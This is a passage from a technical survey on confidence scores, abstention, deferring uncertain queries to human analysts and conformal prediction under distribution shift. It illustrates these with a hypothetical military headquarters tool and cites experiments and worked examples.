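The proof for conformal risk control does not apply directly to selective risk, because it assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. A stricter threshold can increase the share of answers that are wrong, even though it never increases their number. For example, if 35 of 700 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes one right answer, the selective risk rises from 35/700 to 35/699. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the error can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount.

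Several papers in 2026 tried to repair the proof. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bounds the excess by how far the threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. If it moves by at most *K* places in the ranking, the margin is

$$\beta = \frac{2 \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\, E[K]}{n+1}$$

With α = 0.05, 999 calibration queries and an average *K* of 5, β is about one percentage point. *K* tends to be small when the scores rank answers well, but the team has to estimate it.

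Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that this margin must be divided by the answer rate to convert it into an error rate among answered queries. The formula Angelopoulos gives for selective classification omits this division. At an answer rate of 70%, a margin of one percentage point becomes 1.4 points, which is tolerable. At 5% it becomes 20 points, which makes the guarantee practically worthless for a tool that answers so few queries.

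Wang and colleagues also constructed a case in which an earlier method's threshold leads to an error rate above the limit, even though the queries are drawn independently from one source. Their method starts from a threshold known to be safe and allows the tool to answer only slightly more queries. Suppose the headquarters team knows that its tool gets 2% wrong when it answers half of all queries, and the error limit is 5%. With 999 calibration queries, the threshold can move past at most 14 more calibration scores. The tool would then answer a little over 510 queries out of 1,000, far fewer than the 700 at which its error rate reaches 5%.

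*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. For a team that wants to limit errors among answered queries, the binomial bound is still the easiest method to defend because it makes no assumption about the shape of the risk-coverage curve and an auditor can check it with a spreadsheet.

### Training a model to rank its own answers

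All these methods use the scores as they are, and no choice of threshold can improve a bad ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains the model to produce a better ranking. It argues that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good abstention.

Good calibration is not enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the earlier example of a tool that puts 65% on every answer shows. It isn't necessary either. A tool that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.25 separates them perfectly. This argument holds for a fixed answer rate, or for an error limit checked on labeled data. It does not apply to Chow's rule, which compares the confidence itself with a ratio of costs.

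The training method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. The model answers 48 questions 32 times each and states its confidence every time. The procedure ranks all 1,536 answers by confidence and gives the answer at rank *r*, counted from the least confident, a weight of

$$w_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N - j + 1}$$

Here *N* is 1,536. An answer scores plus its weight if it is right and minus its weight if it is wrong. The weight is nearly 0 for the least confident answer, about 0.7 in the middle and about 7.9 for the most confident, so a confident mistake lowers the score far more than a hesitant one. The weights come from the AURC formula, so training is driven by the same emphasis on confident errors that critics of AURC dislike.

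The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They compared the new reward with one for correct answers alone and with one that also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. They tested the trained models on two sets of similar questions and on six out-of-domain sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

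| Training reward | AURC, in domain | AURC, out of domain | Calibration error, in domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Correct answers only | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Ranking by confidence | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The model trained for calibration had by far the lowest calibration error but a worse AURC than the one trained for ranking. Among the 10% of in-domain answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right after training for ranking, compared with 53.5% after training for calibration. Out of domain, training with either of the older rewards resulted in a worse AURC than no extra training.

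The out-of-domain advantage depends on the training setup. With 32 or 16 questions per batch instead of 48, the AURC rose to 0.47 or 0.48, which is about the same as with the older rewards or slightly worse. Nearly all of the increase was on mathematics.

When the researchers measured confidence by agreement among eight replies, the model trained only for correct answers had an AURC of 0.37 in domain and 0.38 out of domain. Both figures are better than those of the model trained for ranking when it stated its own confidence. Combining training for ranking with agreement lowered the AURC only slightly further, to 0.35 and 0.37. A buyer that can't retrain a commercial model can therefore get most of the benefit by paying for eight replies per query.

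The researchers also simulated use in a risky setting with medical exam questions. The models answered 57% to 59% of the questions correctly overall, and the target was 75% accuracy on the questions they answered. The model trained only for correct answers could not reach the target at any threshold. Only 66.6% of its most confident answers were right, with or without temperature scaling.

The model trained for calibration reached 81.0% on the questions used to choose the threshold but only 72.2% on new ones. The model trained for ranking scored 78.9% on both but answered only 3.0% of the questions. At that rate, the headquarters tool would handle 30 of its 1,000 queries and send the other 970 to analysts.

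The accuracy figures also come from very few answers, about 38 for the model trained for ranking and 18 for the one trained for calibration. With 8 errors in 38 answers, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 35%, above the 25% that the target allows. The comparison favors training for ranking, but does not show that either model would meet the target in use.

### Whether models abstain on their own

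A threshold is applied from outside the model, but a model can also abstain by replying that it doesn't know or that the question lacks information. This matters most for questions with no right answer. If a user asks how much fuel a convoy needs but doesn't give the number of vehicles, the best reply is to ask how many there are.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, some lacked key details, and others concerned things nobody knows. Abstention ranged from nearly all questions in one set of famous unknowns to nearly none in a medical set with missing patient details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

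Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but still answered it.

These tests used old models, but at least some newer ones show the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs, each with an image and an instruction for a robot. When the object in the instruction was missing from the image, the models abstained 41.3% of the time. When the instruction could refer to several objects, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, larger models did no better, and more reasoning again reduced abstention. Ambiguity may be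 the more worrying problem for a headquarters, where "the damaged vehicle" can easily match three reports.

Current models differ in how often they guess on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54 to Claude's 46. Gemini must therefore have given fewer wrong answers, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not have seen.

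Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of the way developers train and grade them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. They recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for hallucination.

Rare subjects are another weak point. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist and reports that their responses predict how they handle real but rare concepts. A defense team could run a similar test with little effort by asking its tool about invented equipment names and counting how often it describes the equipment as if it existed.

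Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure helps, but not reliably. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a careful system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt told models to ask for help whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 100%, a model should ask for help on almost every question, but only 13 of 20 wordings of the prompt made GPT-4o do so more than 80% of the time. A team that puts its threshold in the prompt therefore has to test the exact wording, which it can avoid by using ordinary software to compare the confidence score with the threshold.

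### Errors made with high confidence

Some wrong answers get the same confidence score as the highest-scoring right ones, so no threshold can separate them. In the table for the headquarters tool, 3 of the 300 most confident answers are wrong. If all 300 have a stated confidence of 100%, the tool has to either give them all, with an error rate of 1%, or defer every query.

Language models commonly give wrong answers with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen even when other tests show that the model knows the right answer. *HACK* (2025) found that, among wrong answers to questions where the model had the knowledge, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. The problem appeared with every measure, so switching to another score may catch some of these errors but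 is unlikely to catch them all.

Agreement among samples has the same limit, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. To catch these errors, a team needs information that the score doesn't contain. It could check each answer against the source report, or send certain kinds of query, such as suspected cyber intrusions, to an analyst whatever the score. Analysts should also check a random sample of the most confident answers, because no one will notice these errors if the tool defers only its doubtful answers.

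## Sending uncertain queries to human analysts

When the headquarters tool answers 700 of its 1,000 daily queries and gets 35 wrong, its selective risk is 5%. The error rate of the whole system is different, because analysts also make mistakes on the 300 queries they receive. If the tool's answer rate is *A*, its selective risk is *r*, and analysts err on a share *h* of the deferred queries, the overall error rate is

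$$A\,r + (1-A)\,h$$

If analysts get 10% of the deferred queries wrong, they add 30 errors, and the overall error rate is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. If they get 40% wrong, they add 120 errors, and the overall rate is 15.5%.

The second case is plausible because the tool defers the hardest queries. It would have got 165 of those 300 wrong, and a garbled report is hard for a person too. Testing analysts on a random sample of all queries would underestimate their error rate on the deferred ones. Suppose they would err on 120 of the deferred queries but only 30 of the other 700. Their error rate in the test would be 15%, so a planner would expect 45 errors on the deferred queries and an overall error rate of 8%. The true overall rate would be 15.5%, slightly worse than if analysts had answered every query.

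The tool would still save analysts 70 hours of work a day. At six minutes per query, they would need 100 hours to answer all 1,000 queries and 30 hours to review 300. The benefit of that review also depends on the analysts' error rate. Compared with letting the tool answer everything, analysts prevent one error per 13 minutes of work if they err on 10% of deferred queries, and one per 40 minutes if they err on 40%.

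### Learning to defer

Chow's rule can be adjusted for an analyst who makes mistakes. If the analyst has a probability *h*(*x*) of getting query *x* wrong, the tool should answer when

$$p(x) > 1 - h(x) - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}$$

With the earlier losses of 1 for a review and 20 for a wrong answer, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85 if the analyst errs 10% of the time and to 0.55 if the analyst errs 40% of the time.

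Methods that compare the model's likely error with the person's are called learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to minimize the loss of the whole system:

$$L = \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\ell_{\text{person},i} + s_i\,\gamma\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the model defers query *i* and 0 if it answers, the two $\ell$ terms are the losses from the model's and the person's answers, and γ is the penalty added for each deferral. If the person's loss is the same on every query, the last two terms add up to a constant for each deferral, and the method reduces to ordinary abstention. It therefore improves on abstention only when the person's skill varies from query to query.

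Suppose the tool has a 70% chance of being right about each of two reports, one of equipment failure and one of cyber intrusion. The analyst on duty, a former mechanic, gets 95% of equipment failures right but only 60% of intrusions. If a review counts as 0.05 of an error, the expected loss from deferring the equipment report is 0.10, compared with 0.30 from answering it. The expected loss from deferring the intrusion report is 0.45, so the tool should answer that one. Under Chow's rule with a perfect analyst, the tool would defer both. If a cyber specialist is available, the team can make the same comparison and may find that deferring the intrusion report to the specialist is better than answering it or sending it to the mechanic.

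For tasks with two possible answers, Madras and colleagues' simplest version sets two thresholds on an existing model's score and sends queries that score between them to a human, so it also works with a purchased model. A more flexible version trains a network that uses both the query and the score. Madras and colleagues tested both versions on simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) later introduced a statistically consistent loss function, which means that minimizing it leads to the best routing rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

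A defense team would have trouble getting the data, because it needs analysts' ordinary answers to queries whose correct answers someone else has established. If the analyst's answer is also the label, the analyst's measured error is zero and the method will defer too many queries. A second, slower review of about 50 deferred queries would be enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 40% one, but not to estimate the error rate for each event type.

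### Queues and surges

When analysts have limited time, the team should send them the queries on which a review prevents the most expected errors. For each query, that number is (1 − *p*) − *h*, the tool's chance of being wrong minus the analyst's. These aren't always the queries with the lowest confidence. If the tool has a 50% chance of being right and the analyst has a 55% chance, a review prevents 0.05 expected errors. If the tool has a 70% chance and the analyst has a 95% chance, it prevents 0.25, so the second query should go first.

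In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) limited human workload in a system that checks wildlife camera photos for animals. They searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the highest combined accuracy within a maximum deferral rate, and settled on deferring 1% of photos. They estimate that this cuts human review from 302 hours a month to about 3. But the 302 hours assume 10 seconds for each of 109,000 photos, and they estimate only one second for easy photos, which would bring the total closer to 30 hours. A headquarters that used the average time per query to plan for deferred queries would be short of staff, because deferred queries probably take longer.

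Even with enough staff on average, queries have to wait. Suppose five analysts can each spend 6.5 hours a day on reviews, enough for 325 queries. If queries arrive at random times and the load stays steady, the average wait is roughly

$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{deferred queries}}$$

With 300 deferred queries a day, the wait is 1/25 of a working day, or about 16 minutes. A 7% increase to 320 queries raises the wait to 1/5 of a day, or 78 minutes, which is five times as long.

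A backlog of deferred queries can last well beyond the crisis that caused it. If queries double to 2,000 a day for three days and the tool still defers 30%, analysts receive 600 deferred queries a day and finish 325. After three days, 825 are waiting. Once the load returns to normal, the team can do only 25 extra reviews a day, so it needs 33 working days to catch up. The real backlog could be larger, since crisis reports are often unfamiliar and the tool may defer more of them.

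The quickest way to clear a backlog is to loosen the threshold. On the headquarters tool's risk-coverage curve, going from 700 to 900 answers per 1,000 queries raises the number of errors from 35 to 130. On a day with 2,000 queries, this cuts deferrals from 600 to 200, which the analysts can handle, but raises the tool's errors from 70 to 260. If analysts err on 10% of the queries they review, total errors rise from 130 to 280. If they err on 40%, the total rises only from 310 to 340, because analysts with that error rate do little better than the tool on the additional queries it answers.

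Any error limit the team tested at the old threshold no longer holds at the new one. The team would be safer testing a second threshold for surges in advance and deciding who may switch to it. It can also keep the old threshold and sort the queue by consequence, so that a suspected cyber intrusion doesn't wait behind a broken generator.

### What to tell the analyst

Most evaluations of deferral combine the tool's answers with answers people gave earlier while working alone. This assumes that people judge a query the same way when they know a machine has passed it to them. Two experiments tested this assumption, and people behaved differently in both.

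Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants to judge 80 photos that their system had deferred. Each participant saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Participants were right 60.4% of the time when they saw the deferral note and 57.4% when they didn't. They were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. They did best, at 61.9%, when they saw only the note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder.

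The prediction lowered accuracy on average because people followed it more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photos the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The average loss was 1.8 points because the researchers had chosen the photos so that the model was right on exactly half. Among all the photos the system deferred, the model was right on 57.7%. Weighted by that share, the loss is only about 0.7 points, so the case for hiding the tool's answer is weaker than the experiment's averages imply. The case is stronger for a tool whose deferred answers are mostly wrong, like the one at headquarters.

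The second experiment found that deferral can also mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. The clinicians first judged three patients without AI, then six more with a model's score for each condition. For about half the clinicians, the researchers withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

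| On conditions with wrong or withheld scores | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the model's incorrect scores were withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they still missed more of the needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference between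 working with and without AI, but not the difference between the two groups that used AI.

The experiments' results may conflict because Bondi and colleagues' system deferred a whole photo, while the medical one filled in some conditions and deferred on others. A headquarters tool that extracts facts from reports would resemble the medical system. If it enters the unit and the location but leaves a doubtful "injuries" field blank, an analyst may read the blank as "no injuries". Writing "not assessed" in the field might help, but the clinicians in the medical experiment also saw an explicit message, so the team should test its wording and count missed items separately from false ones.

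### Shortlists from conformal prediction

The headquarters tool can also send the analyst a conformal prediction set such as "fire or equipment failure". *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a randomized trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of proper names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without the model's help, 50 saw its top three answers every time, and 50 saw conformal sets that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did.

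People with conformal sets were more accurate than those with three fixed answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than those working alone. They were not consistently faster. On the emotion task, people working alone were fastest, perhaps because reading a list takes time. Shortlists therefore may not reduce the six minutes per review.

Two other results make the trial less encouraging for deferral. The conformal sets helped most when they had only one member, and the headquarters tool doesn't send those cases to analysts. The model alone was also more accurate than people who had its sets on two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, while people who made the final decision with its sets were right 59.1% of the time.

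Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, propose going further and requiring the expert to choose from the set. The expert then doesn't have to judge when to trust the tool. To predict how well this would work, they start from how often the expert confuses each pair of answers when working alone. If $C_{yy'}$ is the probability that the expert picks *y′* when the truth is *y*, the chance of success with a set that contains the truth is

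$$P(\text{right} \mid y \in \text{set}) = \frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in \text{set}} C_{yy'}}$$

Suppose that when the true type is fire, an analyst says "fire" 60% of the time, "equipment failure" 20% of the time and something else the other 20%. If the analyst must choose from the set "fire or equipment failure", the formula gives an accuracy of 0.60/0.80, or 75%. If 95% of fires got this set and the rest got sets without "fire", the analyst would be right for 71% of fires. Restricting the choice would help as long as the sets included "fire" for more than 80% of fires.

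Straitouri and colleagues search for the value of α that gives the expert the best chance of success. Their results suggest that experts could make about 80% fewer errors, but these results come from simulations that used the formula in place of people's actual choices. Requiring experts to choose from the set is also risky when coverage is uneven. In the earlier example of drones that crash into equipment, the sets contained the right type only 14% of the time. An analyst who had to choose from those sets would be wrong on at least 86% of the crashes, even after seeing a photo of the drone. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A headquarters would need an easier override, such as a "none of these" button.

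It isn't clear how an analyst who is free to choose should best use a prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a calibrated probability can go straight into a decision rule such as Chow's, but a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. They describe several strategies people might follow. Given the set "fire or equipment failure", one analyst might treat the two as equally likely, another might plan for the worst case and send the fire crew, and a third might form an opinion first and use the set only to check it.

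Suppose the third analyst initially thinks there is a 60% chance of cyber intrusion and a 20% chance each of fire and equipment failure. The 90% guarantee doesn't hold for each set separately, so it would be a mistake for the analyst to apply it to this one by cutting the chance of intrusion to 10% and raising the other two to 45% each. The analyst may also know something that the tool doesn't, for example from a call to the unit, and then even a calibrated probability can mislead if the analyst trusts it over better information.

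Hullman and colleagues add that when people have no information beyond the model's, statistical predictions tend to beat theirs on average. This suggests that the tool should send analysts the queries they can investigate further, for example by opening another file or calling the unit. A shortlist is most useful when analysts can tell from it what to look for.

Neither the photo experiment nor the trial of conformal sets tested shortlists on deferred queries alone. A headquarters could run that test by attaching shortlists to a random half of its deferred queries. About 400 double-checked answers in each half would probably be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy.

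### Evidence from national-security tasks

Two studies of how people use advice from AI come closer to military work, though neither involved a tool that defers. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. In the full sample, participants changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

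*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, and the public group 11.6%. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record, switching 8.5% of the time after advice from a tested source and 4.6% after advice from an untested one. For the public group, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

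Kahn and colleagues take this as some evidence that military education leads to better-calibrated trust. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were students looking at aircraft shapes, so the result may not hold for experienced analysts reading reports.

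The cadets' response to the adviser's record still suggests that at least some military users will adjust to information about reliability, which is encouraging for a tool with calibrated confidence. Ignoring good advice can be as dangerous as following bad advice. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

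For intelligence work, the closest study is a design project funded by the US Department of Defense and described in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues worked with language analysts on ways to mark doubtful passages in summaries written by language models. They sketched about 150 designs and kept eight, including blurring, fading and striking through the text. In their proposed system, a second AI agent compares the summary with its sources and flags passages as obviously, likely or conceivably uncertain. Users who choose to see only the obvious cases get fewer false alarms but miss more real problems, the same trade-off as in setting a threshold for deferral.

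Armstrong and colleagues chose the designs using their own criteria, such as whether a passage looks as uncertain as it is, and feedback from analysts. They didn't measure whether analysts who saw the marks made fewer mistakes. Blurring might make an analyst check a passage or skip it, and finding out which would take an experiment like the one with clinicians.

### Answers that the tool did not defer

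Deferral may also make users check the remaining answers less carefully, because they may assume that any answer the tool didn't defer is safe. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Deferral raises the accuracy of the answers users see, from 80% to 95% at headquarters, so it could plausibly lead to more of these errors. The experiments on deferral don't settle the question, because Bondi and colleagues showed people only deferred photos, and Jabbour and colleagues' main analysis covers only the conditions with wrong or withheld scores.

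At a selective risk of 5%, relaxed checking would do limited damage. Suppose users normally catch half of the 35 errors in the tool's 700 daily answers. If they stopped checking, about 18 more errors a day would get through, raising the overall error rate by less than two percentage points. Having analysts who err on 40% of deferred queries rather than 10% would raise it much more. But if the tool's error rate rose to 15%, users who no longer checked would let through all 105 errors and probably wouldn't notice the increase.

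A team can measure this directly by placing a few answers it knows to be wrong among the automatic ones and tracking what share of them users catch. Running the test in a training copy of the system keeps the wrong answers out of the record. If the share falls over several months, users have begun to assume that any answer the system doesn't defer is right.

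## How operational use breaks the guarantees

Recalibration, conformal prediction and tested abstention thresholds all assume that new queries resemble the calibration set. Military operations change what people report, how often they report it and what the reports mean, so a tool's error rate can rise from 5% to 15% even if the tool itself doesn't change.

Each method requires operational queries to resemble the calibration or test data in a different respect. Recalibration works only if answers with a given score are right as often in use as they were in the calibration set. Conformal prediction needs operational and calibration examples to be exchangeable, so that the correct answer's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A binomial bound on selective risk holds only if the error rate among answered queries is the same in use as in the test.

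### Five kinds of change

The most obvious change is a new kind of query. Suppose the headquarters tool's calibration set comes from land exercises, and the command then moves to a port and starts to receive reports about ships. The model may be right less often at the same level of confidence, so the fitted temperature is wrong. The correct event type also tends to get a lower probability than before, so more prediction sets leave it out. If 30% of queries are of the new kind and the sets contain the right answer for only half of them, total coverage falls from 90% to

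$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.78$$

The abstention threshold offers some protection against unfamiliar queries, but only if the tool's confidence drops on them. If the tool still answers 70% of the new queries and gets 30% of those answers wrong, it makes about 63 errors on them and 25 on the familiar reports, and its selective risk rises from 5% to 12.5%. If it answers only 20% of the new queries, at the same error rate, the selective risk is 7.7%.

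Event types can also become more or less common while the reports of each type stay the same. Suppose that of every four reports with a corrected score of 0.75 for fire, three describe fires and one describes an equipment failure. Then a faulty batch of generators triples the number of equipment failures. Reports with that score now describe three equipment failures for every three fires, so the score should be 0.50. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this link between class frequencies and calibration as well established.

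When the frequencies of event types change, the coverage of conformal sets stays the same for each type, but their average coverage changes. In the earlier example, the sets contained the right type for 94% of routine reports and 14% of reports about drones that crash into equipment. If reports of these crashes rise from 5% to 15% of the total, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82%. Selective risk also moves toward the error rate on whichever event types have become more common.

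Sometimes the wording of reports stays the same but its meaning changes. For years, repeated login failures may have meant a faulty card reader, and analysts labeled them as equipment failures. Then an enemy starts guessing passwords, and the same words describe a cyber intrusion. The recalibrated confidence, the sets and the threshold are now all wrong for these reports. But the model gives the same text the same scores, so the answer rate and set sizes do not change, and users see nothing unusual.

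An adversary can cause such changes on purpose, for example by making an intrusion look like a broken card reader. If the adversary controls 5% of the reports and the prediction sets miss the correct answer on all of them, total coverage falls only to 85.5%, because the other 95% of reports still have 90% coverage. That average is not reassuring if the missed reports are the attacks. An adversary who adapts also makes new queries depend on how the tool handled earlier ones, so a new calibration set may be out of date soon after the team installs it.

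The tool can also change while the queries stay the same. A vendor may update the model, or a unit may install a compressed copy that fits on a laptop. The exchangeability proof requires the same formula to produce the calibration scores and the new score, which is no longer the case after such a change. The temperature and abstention threshold were also fitted to the old version's scores. The old calibration set still represents the queries, so the team can run it through the new version. Event types would need no new labels from analysts, but free-text answers would need grading again.

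### How far coverage can fall

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss of coverage that holds for any data. Let $R(Z)$ be the list of scores for the calibration examples and the new query, and let $R(Z^i)$ be the same list after the new query trades places with calibration example *i*. Then

$$P\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big)$$

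The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The weights $\tilde{w}_i$ express how much the team trusts each calibration example, and the team has to fix them in advance. In ordinary conformal prediction every weight is 1/(*n* + 1), so coverage falls by at most about the average distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping examples doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

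Suppose that 100 of the headquarters team's 499 calibration reports come from an old reporting system, and that their scores have nothing in common with current ones. Those 100 distances are at most 1 and the other 399 are zero. The loss of coverage is therefore at most 100/500, or 20 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 70%.

The bound is safe but can be very loose, and in this case the real loss of coverage would be much smaller. The threshold is the 450th smallest score. Even if the old reports had the 100 lowest scores, the threshold would be the 350th smallest of the 399 current ones, which gives coverage of 350/400, or 87.5%.

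Slow drift can matter as much as a sudden break. Barber and colleagues show that for independent examples, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the two examples' own distributions. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0002 from one report to the next, the bound on the loss with 499 reports is 499 × 0.0002, or about 10 percentage points. With 999 reports it would be about 20. A larger calibration set reduces the effect of chance, but if the team has to fill it with older reports, those reports may do more harm than good.

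The distances are measured between scores, not between the reports themselves, so a new letterhead or unit name doesn't reduce coverage if it doesn't affect the scores. Barber and colleagues also prove that coverage can rise by no more than the same sum plus a small term for the sample size. Mild changes in the scores can therefore do little harm, but without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether the sets will be too short or too long. If new queries are nothing like the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without such assumptions.

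Two of their experiments show roughly how large the loss is on real data, though with simple statistical models rather than language models. In one, they predicted how much electricity two Australian states would exchange, using 3,444 readings taken over two and a half years. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values. When the researchers shuffled the readings into random order, coverage was 89.9%, so drift over time explains nearly all of the shortfall. In the original order, coverage was below the 85.2% average for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the exchanges were harder to predict.

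The other experiment used 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The split imitates election night, when eastern counties tend to report first. Coverage was only 74.3%. A headquarters could easily repeat the mistake by calibrating its tool on whichever units send in their checked reports first.

### Why the loss can't be computed without labels

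The team can't compute the bound without knowing the new query's correct answer, because the bound includes that answer's score. Suppose two headquarters receive identical reports of login failures, but one has broken card readers and the other has intruders guessing passwords. The tool produces the same scores and prediction sets at both, so no calculation from the reports and outputs can show which headquarters has lost coverage.

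*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) starts from a simpler bound, based on a single distance between the score distributions in calibration and in use, but calls it impractical to estimate without knowing the distributions. In the example with 30% new queries, the distance is at most 0.30 because the other 70% of queries haven't changed. From that limit alone, the team could guarantee only 60% coverage, and it would need labels to learn that the true figure is 78%.

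With labels, the team no longer needs the bound, because it can count how many sets contain the right answer. A random sample of 200 labeled queries from current operations would estimate coverage with a standard deviation of about three points, small enough to tell 78% from 90%. But ordinary work doesn't label queries at random. Analysts work out the answers to the queries the tool defers, while the queries it answers itself, where an unnoticed error does the most damage, usually get no label.

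### Recalibrated confidence under shift

A fitted temperature corrects the overconfidence found in the calibration set, but models are usually more overconfident on unfamiliar queries. For example, if answers with a raw score of 0.90 are right 75% of the time in the calibration set, the fitted temperature is 2. If such answers are right only 60% of the time on new reports, the correct temperature is 5.4, and a tool that keeps the old one still reports 0.75.

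Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They fitted temperatures for image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested the classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Calibration error was low for mild distortion and rose significantly as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models did better under strong distortion, and about five models gave most of the benefit.

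Their test on text is closer to sorting incident reports. They trained a small classifier on ten newsgroup topics, which it identified correctly 95.5% of the time, and then gave it posts from ten other topics. Every available answer was now wrong, so its uncertainty should have risen sharply, but with temperature scaling it hardly rose. The headquarters tool could fail in the same way if units began to report a seventh type of event.

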